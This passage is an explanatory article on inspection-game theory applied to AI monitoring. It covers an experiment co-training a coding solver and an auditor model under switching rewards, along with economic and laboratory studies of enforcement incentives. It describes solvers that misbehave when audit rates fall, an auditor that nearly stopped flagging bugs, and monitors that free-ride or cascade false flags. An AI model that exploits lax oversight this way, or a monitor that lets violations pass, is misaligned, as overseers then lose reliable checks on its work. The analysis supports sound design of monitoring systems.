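Agarwal and colleagues also consider audits decided by a fallible judge. If the judge recognises 90% of violations and wrongly condemns 10% of good answers, the auditor has to audit about 31% of answers instead of 25% to cancel the solver's gain.

In this version, the auditor earns the catch reward whenever the judge condemns an answer, rightly or wrongly. The judge wrongly condemns one good answer in ten, so when the reward is above 5.5 in the example, the auditor gains by auditing every answer, even if the solver always behaves well. The solver does behave well, but the judge has to review every answer. That may be acceptable if the judge is a program that is cheap to run, but not if it is a person with a full queue.

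### Other assumptions, other results

The political scientist George Tsebelis made the argument about penalties in 1989 and 1990, in work on criminals and police. Economists in Becker's tradition had assumed that the government could raise the fine while holding the chance of being caught steady. Tsebelis let the police respond as well. His result depends on the penalty not affecting the inspector's own reward. If the inspector keeps the fine, as Becker and Stigler proposed, a heavier fine also raises r_catch, and violations fall.

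It also depends on neither side being able to commit in advance. *Rewarding policemen increases crime* (Andreozzi, 2004) studied an inspector who moves first, so potential offenders respond to an inspection rate that is already set. In that case, stronger incentives to enforce the law lead to more violations.

A variation on the example shows how this can happen. Suppose the auditor also loses 0.6 for each violation it misses, and announces its audit rate in advance. If it audits slightly more than 25% of answers, the solver always behaves well, and the auditor loses 0.15 per answer on audits that find nothing. If it audits slightly less than 25%, the solver always misbehaves, and the auditor catches only about a quarter of the violations, for an average loss of 0.225 per answer. The auditor therefore prefers to deter violations. If the reward for a catch doubles to 2, allowing violations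 earns the auditor 0.025 per answer, so it prefers the lower audit rate, and the solver switches from never misbehaving to always misbehaving.

A deployed AI monitor resembles this inspector in that its weights stay fixed while the agents it watches may adapt. But an auditor would learn to leave violations for later only if its training rewarded it for results after the solver had adapted. Agarwal and colleagues scored each auditor update against the solver as it was at the time, so training did not reward that strategy.

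*Black Sheep or Scapegoats?* reaches a similar result by assuming instead that the principal sees only how many offenders the enforcer catches. In its simplest case, the share of people who offend is 1 − pT, where p is the chance of being caught and T is the fine. The share caught is p(1 − pT), which is small both when the enforcer barely looks and when hardly anyone offends. With a fine of 1, monitoring at 25% and at 75% both catch 18.75% of the population, but three times as many people offend under the weaker monitoring. An enforcer who cares only about money and effort chooses the weaker monitoring because it earns the same for less work.

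The table shows how two enforcers respond to a bounty for each offender they catch, when monitoring at rate p costs them p². The first loses nothing from violations, while the second loses 1.5 times the share of people who offend.

| Bounty | Indifferent enforcer: monitoring | People who offend | Motivated enforcer: monitoring | People who offend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 100% | 75% | 25% |
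| 1 | 25% | 75% | 62.5% | 37.5% |
| 9 | 45% | 55% | 52.5% | 47.5% |

The bounty makes the indifferent enforcer monitor more and the motivated one monitor less, because it moves both towards the monitoring rate that produces the most catches. No bounty can get the indifferent enforcer to monitor more than 50% of the time. Doubling the fine lowers that maximum to 25% and still leaves half the population offending. With other distributions of the gains from crime, a higher fine can increase offending.

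A developer can avoid this problem by measuring the violation rate with random checks instead of judging a monitor by how many violations it catches. These checks would also expose an enforcer who lets violations continue.

The inspection game also leaves out how carefully the auditor looks. In *How Policing Incentives Affect Crime, Measurement, and Justice* (Adamson and Rentschler, 2021), a police officer divides a fixed budget between patrolling and investigating. The officer earns a bonus for each crime that ends in a punishment and expects a reprimand for punishing the wrong person. As the bonus grows relative to the reprimand, the officer patrols more and investigates less. Crime falls at first because the officer interrupts more thefts, but beyond some point it rises because punishing innocent people does little to deter thieves.

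The clearance rate, the share of thefts for which someone is punished, can keep rising while crime and wrongful punishments both increase. An AI monitor with limited computing power has a similar tradeoff between reading more items and reading each one properly, so its developer shouldn't judge it by the share of cases it closes.

### People in the inspection game

Experiments with people support only part of Tsebelis's argument. In *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making*, Rauhut and Junker (2009) had 196 people play for money in a laboratory in Leipzig. The players first earned property by answering quiz questions. Half then became potential thieves and half inspectors, and they kept those roles for 30 rounds, in groups that changed every round.

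A thief gained 5 points by stealing, and the victim lost 10. An inspector spent 5 points on each inspection and received 10 if it caught a theft. The punishment for a caught thief was 6 points in half of the rounds and 25 in the other half. One group of players started with the light punishment and the other with the heavy one.

The inspectors' rewards stayed the same, so theory predicted theft half the time under both punishments. It also predicted that inspections would fall from 83% to 20% under the heavier one. The observed ranges in the table cover the middle half of the averages for the 15 rounds.

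| | Theft, predicted | Theft, observed | Inspection, predicted | Inspection, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Light punishment first** | | | | |
| Light | 50% | 54–66% | 83% | 48–56% |
| Heavy | 50% | 33–46% | 20% | 31–40% |
| **Heavy punishment first** | | | | |
| Heavy | 50% | 44–52% | 20% | 42–56% |
| Light | 50% | 64–72% | 83% | 54–64% |

Inspectors inspected less under the heavier punishment, but the drop was much smaller than predicted. Theft fell by roughly 20 percentage points, although it was not predicted to fall. The pattern was the same whichever punishment level came first, so practice or boredom can't explain it. *Higher Punishment, Less Control?* (Rauhut, 2009), which also covers 196 players, adds that people learned only slowly in this situation.

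In *Stronger inspection incentives, less crime?*, Rauhut (2015) instead changed the inspectors' reward, with 200 players. A larger reward reduced theft, as the theory predicts, but it also led to more inspections, which the theory does not predict. In both sets of experiments, people's own rewards affected their behaviour more than the theory predicts.

Fines also deterred violations in another experiment, *Encouraging compliance* (2014), but there the theory had predicted this, and had also predicted that bonuses for compliance would encourage violations. Both predictions would follow if the inspector collected the fines and paid the bonuses, because fines would then make inspection more profitable and bonuses would make it more expensive.

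It is uncertain whether AI models would behave more like people or more as the theory predicts. Rauhut and Junker simulated players who knew nothing about their opponents' rewards and responded only to how often they had met theft or inspection. On average, these players stole and inspected as often as the theory predicts, but the rates fluctuated widely. The simulation matched the human results only when about half of what drove each decision was random.

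Reinforcement learning also adjusts a model to past results without requiring it to reason about an opponent. Two models trained together might therefore behave more as the theory predicts than people do, or they might swing back and forth without settling. Agarwal and colleagues cite mathematical results showing that learners in such games can cycle, and that common learning methods do not reliably settle on a mixed equilibrium.

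### Training a coder and an auditor together

The principal would usually rather have a well-behaved solver and an auditor that seldom has to act than the mixed equilibrium, but fixed rewards can't sustain the outcome it prefers. Agarwal and colleagues therefore propose changing the rewards as the models learn. The models adapt gradually, so a principal who notices auditing decline could raise the reward for catches before the solver learns to exploit the decline.

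The experimenters tested this with two copies of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a small open coding model. The solver reads a programming problem and either writes code or abstains. The auditor reads the problem and the code, and either abstains or writes a single test that should fail if the code is wrong. The experimenters check the code with their own tests, so they know which answers are right.

They also decided how much each outcome is worth to the principal:

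| Outcome | Value to the principal |
|---|---|
| Right answer, no flag | 1 |
| Wrong answer, caught | 0.5 |
| Solver abstains | 0.1 |
| Right answer, false flag | −0.3 |
| Wrong answer, missed | −1 |

In each round, a separate program, the controller, chose one of eight reward tables, and the models were trained on that table rather than directly on these values. The solver trained for 75 steps of GRPO against a fixed auditor, and then the auditor trained for 75 steps against the updated solver, under the same table. The controller then measured the average value to the principal on problems kept out of training and chose a table for the next round, favouring tables that had done well recently but still trying the others. The run had 80 rounds.

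One of the eight tables was the default, and the other seven were variations on it. Two rewarded the solver more for abstaining. Others made the solver's penalty for getting caught harsher or milder, rewarded the auditor more for catches, penalized it more for false flags, or penalized both models for bugs the auditor missed.

The comparison runs used fixed rewards. One kept the default reward table throughout, another used a simple reward table with no penalties, and a third trained the solver alone. The results table shows wrong answers as a share of all samples, with eight samples for each of 200 problems.

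| | Wrong answers |
|---|---|
| Start of the switching run | 61.9% |
| After training with switching rewards | 28.6% |
| After training with the default table | 59.8% |
| After training with the simple table | 60.8% |
| After training the solver alone | 62.2% |

Each method had only one main training run. The published margins of error reflect the choice of test problems, not the variation between training runs, which could be large because this kind of training tends to fluctuate. But the switching run's results are so far from those of the other three that chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference.

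### Fewer guesses

The solver gave fewer wrong answers mainly because it abstained, and it seems to have become only slightly better at programming. When Agarwal and colleagues blocked the trained solver from abstaining, 58% of its answers were wrong, down from 61.9% at the start. On problems where it would have abstained, 86% of its answers were wrong. Combined with the 28.6% that were wrong when it could abstain, these figures suggest that it abstained on about a third of samples and still produced nearly as many right answers as before.

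That is a useful improvement, because it avoided many wrong answers while giving up few right ones. It is also harder to achieve than it may look. When the experimenters trained a solver alone and gave it a reward of 0.1 for abstaining, it abstained on 97.5% of samples.

However, the comparison doesn't show that switching the rewards caused the improvement. In the runs with the simple table and with the solver alone, abstaining and answering wrongly both earned zero, so the solver lost nothing by guessing. Under the default table, abstaining and giving a wrong answer that the auditor missed both earned 0.1, so once the auditor stopped flagging, guessing again earned at least as much as abstaining.

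In the switching run, the controller used each of the eight tables between 8 and 11 times. Over all 80 rounds, abstaining earned about 0.17 on average and an uncaught wrong answer about 0.02, so a solver with less than a 16% chance of being right would do better to abstain even if nobody checked its work. No one has tested whether a fixed table with those average rewards would produce much the same behaviour or lead to constant abstention.

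The controller's choices also look close to random. Its final estimates of the eight tables' values ranged only from 0.260 to 0.278, and the default table came third. By then the solver had learned when to abstain, so the estimates don't show how each table would have worked from the start. A run that rotated through the tables in a fixed order would show whether the controller's choices mattered.

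The controller also did better when it changed tables less often. With total training held nearly constant, 40 long rounds gave better results than 80, and 160 short rounds gave worse results than 80. If the rewards change before the models have adapted, the controller can't match each result to the table that caused it. This comparison also had only one run per schedule.

### An auditor that stopped auditing

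Under the default table, the auditor almost stopped writing tests, abstaining 99.7% of the time by round 46. Agarwal and colleagues interpret this as an inspection game in which the auditor loses its incentive to write tests as the solver improves.

That can't be the whole explanation, because the solver was still wrong on about 60% of the samples from problems kept out of training. It may have improved more on the training problems, but the auditor's rewards are a simpler explanation. The auditor never lost points for abstaining, and earned 0.05 for it when the code was right. It lost 2 points for writing a malformed test. An auditor that did this once in ten attempts would lose an average of 0.2 points per answer, as much as it would earn by catching a bug in every fifth answer. As with Bottman and Oblomkov's bug checkers, risk-free rewards for staying silent can stop an auditor from flagging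 bugs even when there are many to flag.

The experiment is therefore only a loose test of the game's predictions. A direct test would raise the solver's penalty, keep the auditor's rewards fixed, and check whether auditing fell while violations stayed the same.

The auditor also contributed less than the solver to the gain from the switching run. Agarwal and colleagues saved both models at eight points in training and tested every saved auditor with every saved solver. The table gives the average value to the principal for four of these pairs.

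| | Auditor from the start | Auditor from the end |
|---|---|---|
| Solver from the start | −0.05 | 0.09 |
| Solver from the end | 0.18 | 0.21 |

The auditor saved at round 22 did best on average across all the solvers, so later rounds of auditor training brought no measurable improvement. In another run, a 3-billion-parameter auditor paired with the 7-billion-parameter solver reached a value of 0.17. This suggests that an auditor can be smaller than the model it audits, at least when the auditor can run its test on the code.

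The auditor's tests were less useful for repairs. When the solver from the switching run saw its auditor's feedback and tried again, it fixed 10 answers and broke 13. The solver from the pair trained with the simple table fixed 15 and broke 4.

### Harder problems and the principal's scale

The solver from the switching run gave wrong answers to 56.8% of 400 problems from LiveCodeBench, a collection of recent programming-contest questions. The figure was 85.3% for the untrained model and 84% for the model trained with the simple table. But the switching-run solver also abstained much more often than the others and solved fewer problems than the simple-table model. It scored below the untrained model, the simple-table model and the solver trained alone on the principal's measure.

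Agarwal and colleagues attribute the lower score to how often the solver abstained, and suggest that its sense of when to attempt a problem didn't suit harder ones. Yet it had judged those problems well, since it got 99% wrong when forced to answer the ones it had skipped.

The principal's scale may be part of the problem. A wrong answer that the auditor catches scores 0.5, five times as much as an abstention. If an answer is almost certain to be wrong, submitting it has a higher expected score than abstaining whenever the auditor has a better than 73% chance of catching it. Abstaining could have lowered the score only if the auditor would have caught about that share of the wrong answers. Otherwise the cause is something else, perhaps that the auditor missed more bugs on the new problems.

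Few users would prefer a wrong program with a warning over an admission that the model couldn't write one. A principal who shares that view should value an abstention above a caught mistake, which might change the ranking of the four systems. The controller optimizes only for the values it is given, so a mistake in them affects everything the two models learn.

### Checking what the auditor passed

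In the basic game, the auditor chooses what to audit without looking at it, but most monitors read an item before deciding whether to flag it. They are also likely to work where nobody has a set of correct tests. Agarwal and colleagues propose a form of backcheck for training these monitors, but have not tested it. A judge reviews every flagged answer and a random share of the unflagged ones. Neither model can predict which unflagged answers the judge will see. If the judge finds a violation that the auditor passed, both models lose points.

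With the starting values in the first table, a 5% random check would not deter the solver by itself. The solver would gain 0.5 points from a violation and lose 2 points one time in 20, or 0.1 on average. For the check alone to deter it, the gap between r_A and r_M would have to exceed 10. If the auditor flags 90% of violations, however, a gap of 2 is more than enough. The random check mostly keeps the auditor working. A penalty of 20 points for each exposed miss lowers the auditor's threshold as much as adding one point to its reward for a catch, because the check exposes one miss in 20.

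All the flagged answers reach the judge but only 5% of the rest do, so a simple average of the judge's results would make the solver look worse than it is. Counting each randomly checked answer 20 times corrects this, although a few unusual answers can then change the estimate a lot. The developer shouldn't record an unchecked answer as correct.

The judge's mistakes may still push the solver's training in the wrong direction if the auditor flags good answers more often than bad ones, because the false verdicts can then fall mostly on good answers. The equilibrium formulas don't apply to this scheme, and nobody has yet worked out replacements.

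### Several auditors at once

A developer could also have several auditors read each answer and call in the judge when enough of them flag it. Agarwal and colleagues did not test this setup, but they expect groups of auditors to have two familiar problems, free-riding and cascades of false flags.

Auditors free-ride when they all share the reward. Suppose 40% of answers are bad, an inspection costs 0.1 points and catches 90% of bad answers, and every auditor earns a point when any of them catches one. A single auditor gains an average of 0.36 points from inspecting, before subtracting the cost. If the auditors' mistakes are independent, a second inspection raises the average reward by only 0.036 points, which is less than it costs, so the second auditor does better to skip the inspection and still collect the shared reward.

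Paying each auditor for its own catches solves this, but the developer then pays twice for the 81% of violations that both would find. If each auditor wrongly flags 5% of good answers, requiring two flags before the judge steps in cuts unnecessary reviews to 0.25% of good answers and still catches 81% of violations. But a lone flag then has no effect, so an auditor that expects the other not to flag has no reason to inspect.

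Cascades can start when auditors see each other's flags. For example, an auditor might flag any answer with at least a 40% chance of being a violation. It initially estimates that chance at 5% for one answer, then sees that another auditor has flagged it. Since violations are 18 times as likely as good answers to be flagged, the first auditor's estimate rises to 49%, and it flags the answer too.

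A third auditor starts with an estimate of 1% and sees two flags. If it treats them as independent, it raises its estimate to 77%. But the second auditor flagged only because the first did, so the two flags together justify an estimate of only 15%. The judge then receives three flags that all rest on one auditor's opinion. Collecting every verdict before showing any to the other auditors would prevent this, but auditors with the same weights could still make the same mistakes.

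Agarwal and colleagues suggest rewarding flags that help the judge reach a correct verdict and penalising unnecessary ones, but acknowledge that it may be difficult to decide which flags were informative. The developer could reward an auditor according to how much its flag improves the judge's decision, so that a copied flag would receive no reward. This would require running the judge with and without each flag, which is practical for an AI judge but rarely for a human one.
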